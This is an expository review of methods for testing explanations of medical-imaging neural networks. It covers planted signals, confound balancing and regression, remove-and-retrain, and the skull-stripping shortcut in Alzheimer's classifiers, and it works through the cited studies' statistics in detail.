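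In the last experiment, the researchers added a timestamp to some of the test images that already had the lens, and audited the 40% network. The timestamp had not appeared in any network's training images. ICON again stayed below 1%, while the classic concept activation vector method gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11%, and its results varied widely between similar sets of test images.

These are good results for ICON, but they depend on Rane and colleagues' assumption that a network can't rely on an artifact it has never seen. Such a network can't have learned to associate the lens with melanoma, but the unfamiliar object might still shift its predictions. Pasting the lens into images and counting how many predictions change would test this.

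Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked whether their networks relied on a planted signal, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to new images that the network had assigned to another class, and measured the share that switched to the class with the planted signal. They treated a network as relying on the signal only if this share was above 85%, and as free of it only if the share was below 10% for all three signals.

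With networks sorted in this way, concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur, even when it was on the list of concepts. When the planted signal wasn't on the list, the other concepts' scores looked much the same whether or not the network relied on the signal. ICON's unexplained share might help then, but it wouldn't identify the signal. Unlike Rane and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues found few false alarms from concept activation vectors, so the number of false alarms may depend heavily on how the concept and the outcome are related in the audit images.

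They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Among people warned about possible planted signals, those who saw concept scores gave the faulty network a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for those who saw only its predictions. Without the warning, no type of explanation led people to reject it conclusively.

### Brain scans with the answer in one region

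Both kinds of test use altered or synthetic images. Siegel and colleagues object that a network trained on scans with artificial lesions learns to detect artificial lesions, which may reveal little about how it processes real anatomy. So in the study described earlier, they kept the original scans and changed what the network had to predict.

A raw measurement such as the volume of the hippocampus is unsuitable as a target because a network could estimate it from the size of the ventricles or the whole head. To remove what a structure shares with the rest of the brain, the researchers collected dozens or hundreds of measurements of other structures, extracted their main patterns of variation and subtracted what these patterns predicted from the structure's own measurement. They prepared ten targets this way, including volumes, brightness values, and the thickness and area of parts of the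 cortex.

To check that the information really was local, they blanked out the region in every scan and trained a new network. For nine of the ten targets, R² fell from between 0.27 and 0.88 to 0.04 or less. For the brain stem it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so some of the information was available elsewhere. (The paper gives the margin blanked out around each region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. With the larger margin, the check would locate the information much less precisely.)

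The researchers then tested heatmaps, which show which parts of a scan a network's output depends on. GradCAM, the most common heatmap technique in brain imaging, builds a coarse map from the activity of a late layer. For eight of the targets, the researchers counted how often the correct region was among the three regions a map highlighted most. GradCAM's rate ranged from 84% for the volume of the caudate nucleus to 0% for two other targets. SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the scan many times and averages how sensitive the output is to each voxel, scored at least 99% on all eight.

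Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted too much, the opposite of GradCAM's problem. The researchers counted a false alarm when a map put high relevance more than 2 cm outside the correct region. False alarms occurred in 8% to 99% of cases, depending on the target and the version of the technique. SmoothGrad's rate was 22% for one target and 5% or less for the other seven. It also did best on a clinical task, in which the network predicted the total volume of white matter lesions and each person's own lesions were the correct region.

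Blanking out a region shows that the network needs it, but not that the network uses nothing else. The corrected volume of the hippocampus is its volume relative to what would be expected from the rest of the brain, so information from the rest of the brain can help a network estimate it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that some relevance outside the region could therefore be faithful to the network, but they argue that in medicine a map should highlight the region directly related to the target. That preference is reasonable, but it means that some of their false alarms may not be errors.

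None of this ranks ICON against probes, since a heatmap shows where the evidence is and a concept score describes what it represents. The method of building targets is also hard to transfer. Researchers can blank out the hippocampus to confirm that the network needed it, but sex and blood pressure have no region of their own to blank out. Constructing an outcome from, say, age and blood pressure in known proportions wouldn't help either, because the network might estimate the blood pressure part from signs of age, and the researchers would again not know what it had used.

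### From planted signals to natural ones

The heatmap study still gives reason for caution about changing the kind of image. Siegel and colleagues ran the same techniques on everyday photographs, using outlines of the labelled objects as an approximate answer. The ranking reversed, with GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation doing well and SmoothGrad less well, so results on photographs would have been a poor guide to choosing a technique for brain scans. ICON's known-answer tests used drawn shapes and skin photographs, so they don't by themselves establish its accuracy on brain scans.

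Explanations can also be less accurate when a network combines several pieces of evidence. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) trained networks on simple images containing a letter and two boxes, using rules that set which objects mattered. Most of the ten heatmap techniques did reasonably well on average when one object decided the answer, but none reached a threshold the researchers considered lenient when the answer depended on a combination, such as both boxes being present. Results on natural backgrounds followed the same pattern but were generally worse. A planted lens or tag is an easy case because it is a single visible object that is either there or not, whereas sex and age probably affect a brain scan in many places and by degrees.

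ICON's low scores for bystanders should still carry over to brain scans, because they follow from the order in which it enters concepts into a regression, and regression works the same way on numbers from skin images and brain scans. If a network's output follows age closely and income is related to the output only through age, income should score near zero in UK Biobank too. There is much less reason to expect accurate shares for concepts that the network uses together or encodes non-linearly, since the tests with the planted lens and timestamp covered neither case.

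Artificial brain scans would allow a closer test. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes how to generate them by deforming an average brain. Each simulated person gets an individual overall shape, and the researcher can add one local deformation for disease and another for bias. The same 2,002 simulated people appear in three matched datasets, one with no bias effect, one with a bias effect near the disease effect and one with a bias effect far from it. Training the same network on each dataset from the same starting point shows what the bias effect changes. Researchers could check concept scores against that difference, after making the bias effect correlate with other concepts as strongly as sex and income do in a real cohort. Even then, the planted effect would be a local change in shape, which is a better model of a lesion than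 of sex, age or a scanner.

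## What does a fall in accuracy after retraining show?

A fall in accuracy in a retraining test is good evidence that the original model relied on the concept, or on something closely tied to it, as long as nothing else important changed between the two training runs. Rane and colleagues ran such a test on their binge-drinking classifier because nobody knows the right explanation of such a model in advance. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

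### The binge-drinking experiment

In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) used 719 measurements of brain structure to distinguish heavy binge drinkers from safe drinkers in IMAGEN, a cohort of adolescents recruited at eight European sites. Their models, which were simpler than deep networks, reached balanced accuracies between about 73% and 78%, depending on whether the scans were taken at age 14, 19 or 22. The UK Biobank experiment followed from this research and tests whether brain scans of middle-aged and older people contain a similar signature.

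Binge drinking usually means having four or five drinks within about two hours, enough to bring blood alcohol to 0.08%, according to *Uncontrolled eating and sensation-seeking partially explain the prediction of future binge drinking*. UK Biobank participants reported how often they binge. Rane and colleagues counted people who answered "weekly" or "daily or almost daily" as binge drinkers and those who answered "never" as controls, and left out everyone in between.

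They drew two samples of about 6,000 people from this pool, with matching age distributions. The natural sample kept the correlation of about 0.23 between being male and binge drinking, while the balanced sample had a correlation of about zero. They trained a 3D ResNet-18 on each sample. This is a standard image-recognition network adapted to three dimensions, and it had already learned general visual features from videos. They trained it five times on overlapping parts of the sample and tested it on about 1,200 held-out people.

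They then used ICON and linear probes, with the same 30 concepts, to explain the network trained on the natural sample. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's output to sex. Once sex was in the regression, drinking itself explained almost nothing more. The probes also ranked sex highly, but gave noticeable scores to body mass index (BMI), past addiction and the outcome itself. Someone with only the probes' scores couldn't tell whether the network was using just sex or a real trace of alcohol as well.

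The networks trained on the natural sample averaged 60.0% accuracy, and those trained on the balanced sample averaged 53.3%. The standard deviation across the five training runs was 0.5 points in both cases. Rane and colleagues treat the 6.7-point gap as an estimate of how much of the accuracy depended on the correlation between sex and drinking.

### Sex is still visible in the balanced sample

One might describe the second set of networks as trained without sex, but nobody removed sex from the scans. Balancing removed only its predictive value. Suppose each sample has 3,000 drinkers and 3,000 controls, and as many men as women. In the natural sample, 1,845 of the drinkers and 1,155 of the controls are men. In the balanced sample, both groups contain 1,500 men, so knowing that someone is a man no longer helps one guess whether he drinks. Turning the natural sample into a balanced one takes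 only 690 replacements, or 11.5% of the people. (Rane and colleagues don't give this calculation or the others about their experiment below.)

A probe could therefore still find sex in the new network, and the network might even benefit from using it. If alcohol affected men's and women's brains differently, a network would need information about a person's sex to interpret the rest of the scan, even though sex alone would be useless for detecting drinking. Balancing tests whether sex served as a stand-in for drinking, which is a different experiment from deleting sex from the images.

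Balancing also weakens the link between drinking and other traits that correlate with sex. A trait that correlates with sex at 0.5 loses about 0.12 of its correlation with drinking, if its relation to drinking within each sex stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the fall in accuracy whether the model relied on sex or on a correlated trait such as head size.

### Could sex alone produce 60%?

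As in the earlier example, a rule that knew everyone's sex and nothing else would be right about drinking 61.5% of the time in the natural sample. A network has to infer sex from the scan and will sometimes get it wrong. If it gets sex right for a share s of people, its mistakes are unrelated to drinking, and r is the correlation between sex and drinking, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,\frac{1+r}{2} + (1-s)\,\frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + r\left(s - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

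Given the correlation of r = 0.23 between sex and drinking, a network that predicts drinking from sex alone would be 59.2% accurate if it identified sex correctly 90% of the time, and 60.4% accurate if it did so 95% of the time. Networks trained to recognise sex do so almost perfectly in UK Biobank, so sex alone could account for all of the original 60.0% accuracy.

Whether it did is less certain, because the network's output is fairly loosely related to sex. If sex explains 40% of the variance in the output, the two correlate at about 0.63. Assuming the outputs for men and for women each form a bell curve, one could correctly guess a person's sex from the output about 79% of the time. By the formula above, knowing sex that accurately would predict drinking with only 56.7% accuracy, below the 59.4% of the training run that ICON explained.

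The missing 2.7 points could come from a weak drinking signal or from other traits associated with drinking. They could also be due to chance, since they amount to only about two standard errors. The outputs also might not follow a bell curve. If most outputs fell on the correct side for the person's sex but a few were extreme, the network could separate men from women well despite the modest correlation. A plot of the outputs for men and women would show whether this happened.

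### What the remaining 3.3 points could be

It would be easy to read too much into the ± 0.5. The five training runs on each sample share one set of test participants, and any two of them also have at least three quarters of their training data in common. The figure therefore describes how much accuracy varies with the part of the training data a network sees, and leaves out the luck of who ended up in the test set. For an accuracy of 53.3% on 1,200 people, the standard error from that source is

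$$\sqrt{\frac{0.533 \times 0.467}{1200}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 50.5% to 56.1%.

This range just excludes 50%, but 50% may be slightly too low a baseline. Rane and colleagues report that 52% of participants in their concept data were binge drinkers. If the test set has the same split, a network that labelled everyone a binge drinker would score 52% without using the scans. A permutation test would help because it compares the network's accuracy with that of networks trained on shuffled labels, which can learn the sizes of the groups but nothing about drinking. A larger test set would help too. If the true accuracy were 53%, the test would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

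The evidence for the fall itself is much stronger. The difference of 6.7 points has a standard error of about 2.0 if the two test sets contain different people, so chance differences in who was tested are unlikely to explain it. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 11 points. The numbers best support Rane and colleagues' statement that "most of the above-chance accuracy disappears", but they are also compatible with a loss of only a third of it.

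ICON's scores can't show whether the rest is a real drinking signal. Predictions that are right 53.3% of the time have a correlation of only about 0.07 with the truth, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variance. A signal this weak would barely show in a chart of ICON shares, so the finding that drinking explains almost nothing beyond sex doesn't rule it out.

The result also provides only limited evidence for choosing between ICON and the probe. Both methods ranked sex highly, so a successful test of sex supports both. They differed on the outcome, BMI and past addiction. The low accuracy on the balanced sample makes a strong drinking signal unlikely, which favours ICON, but it is little evidence either way about BMI. If BMI correlated with drinking at 0.1 among both men and women, a network that predicted drinking from a perfect estimate of BMI alone would be right about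 54% of the time, slightly more often than the networks trained on the balanced sample. Testing the probe's other suggestions would require balancing the sample by BMI or past addiction as well and training again.

### Other reasons for accuracy to fall

Rane and colleagues interpreted the same kind of fall differently in the adolescent study. Boys were more likely than girls to be risky drinkers at most sites, and risky drinking was more common at the British and Irish sites than elsewhere. The researchers tried to remove these links by undersampling, which means dropping people at random from the larger groups until sex and site are no longer associated with drinking. Predictions of binge drinking were then no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the loss of training data, since undersampling had removed 100 to 250 of the roughly 590 people in the training set.

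In that case, either explanation could be right, since a smaller sample and a missing shortcut both lower accuracy. One can separate them by dropping the same number of people at random, without balancing, and measuring how far accuracy falls. The UK Biobank experiment already controls for sample size because its two samples are about the same size. Matching the ages also rules out the possibility that one sample was older, with more age-related change obscuring the effects of alcohol.

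Undersampling discards more data as the correlation grows. When the two outcome groups are the same size and there are as many men as women, the share of people dropped equals the correlation, so 0.23 means losing 23% of the sample and 0.8 would mean losing 80%. *Confounds in neuroimaging* discusses the prediction of physical strength, which differs greatly between men and women. Matching the sexes on strength would discard much of the data from very strong and very weak people, leaving the new model fewer examples and a narrower range to learn from. The UK Biobank researchers could avoid this problem because the cohort is large enough to supply replacements.

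Smaller studies can instead use oversampling, which repeats people from the smaller groups in the training data until the groups are balanced, so nobody has to be dropped. Rane and colleagues used it for their main analysis, and the accuracies of 73% to 78% come from models trained this way. However, repeating people adds no new information about their group, and a model may learn features specific to those individuals.

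The adolescent models' accuracy was no longer significantly above chance when the researchers tested them on a recruitment site left out of training, so it is unclear whether the models had found an effect that holds everywhere. *Exploratory brain-wide analyses predicting binge drinking* (Visontay, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) used scans from age 9 to 10 in a large American cohort to predict whether adolescents would abstain from binge drinking until 16 or 17, and reported poor performance. A weak or absent signal in older adults would therefore not be very surprising, although these studies cover different ages and kinds of drinking.

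It is harder to rule out that the training settings caused the fall in accuracy. Rane and colleagues used identical settings for both UK Biobank samples, including the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. This makes the samples easier to compare, but may put the balanced sample at a disadvantage. Settings tuned on the natural sample, for example, might work best for learning sex, and a fainter drinking signal might need different ones. Training also stopped after 15 rounds without improvement on validation data, which may be too soon for a signal that is slow to learn. Tuning the settings separately on each sample, with equal effort, would test whether they explain the fall.

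Another control would be to draw several natural and several balanced samples, because a single pair can differ by chance in ways unrelated to sex. The spread across five training runs on one sample doesn't measure that variation.

Accuracy can also fall because balancing has removed part of the real signal. This is a minor concern when balancing by sex, because drinking doesn't determine a person's sex. Even if alcohol left a visible trace only in men, a network should still detect it in the balanced sample, where half the people are men. But it would be a serious concern for past addiction, which the probe also identified. To make past addiction equally common among drinkers and controls, researchers would have to choose drinkers with unusually little of it or controls with unusually much. Some of those controls may never binge now because they used to drink too heavily. The two groups'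 brains would then differ less in the effects of alcohol, so accuracy would fall even for a network that detects only those effects.

*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a related danger called collider bias. If a concept is a consequence of both the brain feature and the outcome, holding it fixed can create an association between the two, or reverse one. In the paper's example, people enter hospital because they have either of two diseases. Patients with one disease are then less likely to have the other, even if neither disease protects against the other. The data alone don't show whether a concept is a cause or a consequence, so researchers have to decide from other knowledge before they balance the data on it.

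Balancing can also raise accuracy. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that selecting people this way can remove those who are hardest to classify, citing Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. This bias can't explain the fall in accuracy in the binge-drinking experiment. If it was present, the true accuracy on the balanced sample was even closer to chance.

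Balanced data can also give accuracies below chance, depending on how researchers split them for testing. For example, a dataset might contain 100 people, 25 in each combination of sex and drinking status, with the model tested on each person after training on the other 99. If the test case is a male drinker, the training data contain 24 male drinkers and 25 male controls, so a model that relies only on sex will misclassify him as a control. The same happens for each of the 100 people, so the accuracy is 0%. With thousands of people and a large separate test set, as in UK Biobank, this effect should be negligible.

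Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The same analysis approach*, recommend catching such problems by rerunning the entire analysis on control data for which the expected result is known. In the adolescent study, Rane and colleagues used this approach and found that sex alone and site alone could each predict drinking before balancing but not after.

### Regressing the concept out of the data

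Researchers can also alter the measurements instead of choosing different people. In confound regression, they use a linear model to predict each brain measurement from the concept, then subtract the prediction. For sex, this means subtracting the men's average from each man's value and the women's average from each woman's. The method is popular largely because nobody has to be dropped. As a retraining test, however, it can overstate or understate how much the original model relied on the concept.

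Regressing out a concept can make accuracy fall too far, as Chyzhyk and colleagues found when they predicted age from the resting brain activity of 9,302 UK Biobank participants. They chose to remove head motion because it varies with age and disturbs the images. Without any correction, the predictions were off by 4.82 years on average, compared with 6.95 years for models trained on shuffled ages. After the researchers regressed out head motion, the average error rose to 8.23 years, worse than the 7.12 years they got with shuffled ages.

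The researchers also took models trained on uncorrected data and tested them on people selected so that motion and age were unrelated. The models' error was 5.08 years, against 7.26 with shuffled ages, so the scans contained plenty of information about age that didn't depend on motion. Because motion and age are correlated, subtracting everything that motion predicts had also removed a good part of the age signal. The fall in accuracy after this correction therefore doesn't show that the model had merely measured head motion.

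Confound regression can also leave the concept in the data, or even add it. A linear correction removes only linear traces, and in the adolescent study some non-linear models could still detect sex or site afterwards. Hamdan and colleagues describe how the correction can add the concept. Suppose a questionnaire score takes only whole numbers and averages 2.31 in men and 2.34 in women. After each sex's average is subtracted, every man's score has a different decimal part from every woman's. The difference is too small to matter to a linear model, but a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of thresholds, can use it to identify their sex.

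Hamdan and colleagues tested an extreme case by treating the outcome itself as the concept to remove. In data on whether bank customers would open a term deposit, removing the outcome should have left a small decision tree with nothing to predict, but its AUC rose from 0.75 before the correction to 0.98 after it. They then shuffled each measurement across customers, which destroys any real relation to the outcome. The AUC still rose from 0.48 to 0.99, so the correction must have supplied the information about the outcome.

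With a real concept the effect is usually smaller, but it could hide a fall in accuracy that would have revealed a shortcut. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after regressing out sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to this kind of leakage. A deep network is also non-linear, so regressing sex out of the binge-drinking scans would have been riskier than balancing the sample, which doesn't alter the scans.

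Repeating the analysis with shuffled measurements is a useful check, because any accuracy above chance must then come from the correction. But it can miss leaks. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the correction leaked the concept in a way that depended on how the measurement was distributed within each group, so the shuffled data showed no sign of it. They could detect the leak only by shuffling within each group separately, which is harder when the concept is continuous or there are several concepts.

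## What does it show when accuracy survives retraining?

If a model retrained without a concept is as accurate as the original, the concept was unnecessary for that accuracy, but the original model may still have used it. A brain scan often contains several signs of the same disease, and a network retrained without one of them can learn to use another.

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell patients from healthy people. The networks did almost as well on images that showed little more than the brain's silhouette as on the full scans.

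### Eight versions of the same scans

The researchers took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 controls, matched for age and sex, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). They made eight versions of every scan. Four kept the skull, and the other four went through skull-stripping, a routine step in which software outlines the brain and sets everything outside the outline to zero.

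One version of each kind kept the full range of brightness. The researchers binarised the other three, setting every voxel above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. Binarising erases the contrast between gray and white matter (the "texture") but leaves some of the boundary between tissue and fluid. In skull-stripped images, the lowest threshold leaves little besides the brain's outline, while the higher ones also show the ventricles and shrinkage around the hippocampus.

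They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, varying the split of people and the starting weights. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Brightness values | Skull kept | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Binarised at 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Binarised at 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Binarised at 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Erasing texture from the skull-stripped images lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and did not lower it at the highest threshold. Performance was stable only across the skull-stripped versions, although the abstract describes it as stable across all versions.

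The researchers compared each version with the full-brightness, skull-stripped one using McNemar's test, which is based on the scans that only one of two models classifies correctly. They did this separately for every training run and for three measures: accuracy, the share of patients recognised and the share of controls recognised. Of 600 comparisons, 120 were significant after correction for multiple testing. About 100 of these came from three of the versions with the skull, and only 13 from the binarised, skull-stripped images.

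Those 13 results are weaker evidence of equal performance than they seem. Each test used about 300 scans and a strict correction, and the smallest significant difference in accuracy that Tinauer and colleagues list is about 10 points. A single run would nearly always have missed a real loss of 3 points, so the averages in the table are more informative than the count of significant tests.

For images with the skull, binarising at the highest threshold raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.0%. A binarised image can't contain more information about the disease than the original, so the network trained on the original images must have failed to learn something they contained. In retraining tests generally, accuracy therefore depends on how easily a network finds the remaining signs as well as on how much they reveal. Removing a useful concept could even leave accuracy unchanged because it made another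 concept easier to learn.

### Unnecessary or unused?

Suppose a network can classify 80% of people correctly from either texture or brain shape alone, and it misclassifies the same people either way. A network trained on full scans might use texture, shape or both. If researchers erase texture and train a new network, it will use shape and reach 80% accuracy, whatever features the original used.

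Now suppose the two signs, shape and texture, fail independently. If both follow bell curves, a network that combined them would be right about 88% of the time, and a new network trained without texture would fall back to 80%. If accuracy doesn't fall after retraining, that is evidence that the original network wasn't gaining accuracy by adding texture to shape, though it could still have been using texture instead of shape.

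If a hospital uses the original network and that network relies on texture, a new scanner that renders texture differently could make the network's predictions unreliable. A network trained without texture would be unaffected.

This ambiguity has been part of the method from the start. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to check heatmaps. In both the training and test images, they replaced the pixels ranked highest by a heatmap with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch. They judged a heatmap to be better if accuracy fell more.

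Retraining is needed because damaging an image removes information and also makes the image unfamiliar to the network. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced in a large collection of photographs, a network trained on intact photographs was right only 0.5% of the time. A network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact ones. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, not from lost information.

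The drawback of retraining is that the new network isn't the one the heatmap explains. Hooker and colleagues note that when accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may be uninformative or redundant. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR more as a test of whether a heatmap finds the dataset's key features than of how well it describes a particular model.

The size of the drop in accuracy can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds, using patterns that contained no information about any model. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed one rectangle, because neighbouring pixels can stand in for scattered missing ones but not for a whole missing region. Simply blurring a heatmap, which makes the removed areas more compact, lowered accuracy in 76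 of 81 comparisons and so improved the heatmap's score.

To deal with redundancy, Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more until accuracy falls. The Alzheimer's study partly did this by erasing texture and then, at the lower thresholds, most of the internal anatomy. It didn't test the opposite case, keeping texture but removing the individual outline, which could be done by cutting every aligned scan with the same brain-shaped mask. If a network trained on those images also reached about 80%, neither texture nor the outline would be necessary, and retraining couldn't show which one the original network used. If accuracy fell to 60%, texture alone would probably not have been enough for the original network, and the case that it relied on the outline would be much stronger.

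### What the heatmaps add

Tinauer and colleagues also used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare which parts of the images contributed to the networks' classifications. Heatmaps from the binarised, skull-stripped networks correlated with those from the full-brightness, skull-stripped network at 0.51 to 0.58. For networks trained on images that included the skull, the correlations were only 0.08 to 0.23. The highest correlation came from the 13.75% version, which shows mainly the outline. The researchers take this as a sign that the volume and shape of the brain mask drive the classification.

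The maps would probably be less similar if the original network had used something in an entirely different place, so they do add some evidence. But part of the similarity comes from skull-stripping, regardless of what the networks learned. In the version of the technique that the researchers used, a voxel with a value of zero should receive no relevance, so all skull-stripped maps should be blank outside the brain. Two maps with the same large blank area will correlate to some extent whatever the networks do inside the brain. Skull-stripping also gives every scan a sharp edge in roughly the same place, and the technique's bias towards such edges would make the maps more alike.

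The maps look less similar when only the most relevant voxels are compared. Of the voxels in the top 10% of relevance in either network's map, only about one in six were in the top 10% in both. It is hard to know whether that is low, because the comparison doesn't include two networks trained on the same full-brightness images from different starting weights. If their maps also overlapped by one in six, the binarised networks would be as similar to the original, by this measure, as a network retrained on the original images.

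Even a perfect overlap couldn't rule out that the network relies on texture, since the edge of the brain has both a shape and a brightness. A network that measured how dark the outer cortex looked could produce much the same map as one that traced the brain's outline.

### Is the brain's outline a shortcut?

Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping creates a shortcut. They compare it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. However, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a network that uses the brain's outline may be detecting the disease in a crude but legitimate way. Although the researchers warped every scan to fit a standard brain, they acknowledge that this doesn't fully correct for shrinkage.

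The outline would be a shortcut only if it contained something about the diagnosis besides the anatomy, which is possible. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* points out that skull-stripping adds new edges to the image, and that these may reflect the software's behaviour or a patient's movements as well as atrophy. It also cites evidence that some skull-stripping software behaves differently in different groups of patients.

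Research on ROAR has found the same kind of problem. When researchers fill the removed area with a constant, its shape remains visible, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that a retrained network can learn to predict the class from that shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shape alone contained almost as much information about the class as the whole altered image. One remedy is to fill the gap with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels. Skull-stripping sets everything outside each brain's outline to zero, so the shape of the removed area remains visible.

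The gain from skull-stripping is inconclusive. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports a similar rise, from 78.2% to 82.0%, and attributes it to removing irrelevant information about the skull. In the ADNI experiment, the binarised images with the skull also reached 78.0% without a brain mask, so most of the accuracy doesn't require one.

In a more revealing test, the researchers applied the networks trained on ADNI, without retraining them, to scans from Graz in Austria, 358 of patients and 401 of controls.

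| Images used | Accuracy in ADNI | Accuracy in Graz |
|---|---|---|
| Skull kept, full range | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull removed, full range | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull removed, binarised at 13.75% | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull removed, binarised at 27.5% | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Skull removed, binarised at 41.25% | 81.6% | about 68% |

The advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared, which supports the researchers' suspicion. They also found that the skull-stripped brains in Graz differed systematically in volume from those in ADNI, although the unstripped images were similar. Some feature of the outlines was evidently specific to the dataset or its processing.

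That doesn't make the outline a shortcut, because an offset can spoil a genuine measure of atrophy too. If the software drew every brain in Graz a little too small, healthy brains would look shrunken. The network trained on the 27.5% version did in fact call almost two thirds of the controls patients. A conventional AUC would help here, since it doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. But the reported AUCs match the average of the two groups' accuracies throughout, so Tinauer and colleagues seem to have calculated them from the final yes-or-no answers. (The patients and controls in Graz also came from two separate studies, so disease may not be the only difference between them.)

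The Graz results are also more informative about the original network than the retraining was. If that network had relied only on the outline, it would probably have done about as badly as the network trained on little else. It was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 58.5%, so it probably used something that the lowest threshold erases. Much of this may have been the contrast between tissue and fluid, since the network trained at the 41.25% threshold remained fairly accurate. Texture could account for the rest. None of this could be seen in the ADNI results, where all four skull-stripped networks scored about the same.

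Researchers could test for the shortcut directly by having experts outline some of the brains by hand and subtracting those outlines from the software's. If the differences, which are the software's errors, predicted who had Alzheimer's, skull-stripping would be adding information about the diagnosis to the images.

### Keeping the important part instead

One can also reverse the procedure by keeping only what an explanation ranks highest and training a new model on that. Hooker and colleagues tried this with photographs and found that the test barely separated good heatmaps from bad ones, which is unsurprising because even a random tenth of the pixels gave 63.5% accuracy.

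Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, applied a version called "retain and retrain" to functional MRI data. The data tracked the activity of 53 brain networks over time in people with autism, schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease and in controls. They trained a deep network for each disorder and scored every value in a recording by its importance to the prediction. They then kept the top 5%, set the rest to zero and calculated how strongly the 53 signals correlated with one another. They trained a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, on these correlations.

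For all three disorders, this classifier did better with the selected 5% than with a random 5%. The selected moments therefore seem to be enough for a different model to recognise the disorder. That wouldn't mean that the deep network ignored the other 95%, because a model may use much more data than it needs.

The positions of the zeros may also reveal the diagnosis. The researchers chose each person's 5% using the deep network's prediction for that person, and the network had already learned the diagnoses of the people in the training set. Their own analysis shows that in schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, the important values clustered in short periods for patients and were more evenly spread for controls. A random selection contains no such information, so it isn't a fair baseline. A better baseline would apply each person's pattern of zeros to somebody else's recording. If the classifier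 still did well, it would be using the pattern and not the brain activity.

A group including some of the same researchers later tested whether the order of events in such recordings matters. In *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for fMRI time-series classification* (2024), Popov, Mahmood and colleagues shuffled the time points in the training data from two large cohorts, then tested the resulting networks on intact recordings. Of two common types of network, LSTMs usually lost a little accuracy and transformers sometimes improved. This needn't contradict the finding about short periods, since a network can detect an unusual moment without using information about what came before it.

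As a control, Popov and colleagues trained the same types of network to tell normal recordings from time-reversed ones. Both succeeded, so the data contained information about order and the networks could learn at least some of it. The Alzheimer's study has no equivalent control, such as a version in which texture is the only sign available, so it is unclear whether its small network could have used texture. But a network trained on ordered recordings might still rely on the order, just as one trained on full scans might rely on texture.

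### Sixteen features in place of 768

Researchers can also discard parts of a model's representation of a scan instead of parts of the scan itself. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this with a foundation model, a large network trained on general data before being applied to a particular task. The model was trained on more than 85,000 brain scans without using diagnoses, and each of its 12 layers summarises a scan in 768 numbers.

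To make these numbers readable, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much smaller network that rewrites the 768 numbers, h, as a longer list of 1,536 features, z, and then tries to reconstruct h from z:

$$z = \operatorname{Top}_{16}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Top₁₆ keeps the 16 largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b and c to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The limit of 16 features per scan is meant to make each feature represent a single property. In practice, most features never become active. GeoSAE adds a penalty for describing similar scans differently, which increased the number of active features from 23 to 161. GeoSAE then labelled each feature with the clinical variable it correlated with most strongly after adjustment for age.

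Of the 926 people with mild cognitive impairment on whom the features were tested, 343 went on to develop Alzheimer's disease. A logistic regression using the 16 most frequently active features predicted who would develop it with an AUC of 0.746. The AUC using all 768 numbers in the representation is 0.732 in the paper's introduction but 0.687 in its results table. In either case, most of the representation was unnecessary for this prediction.

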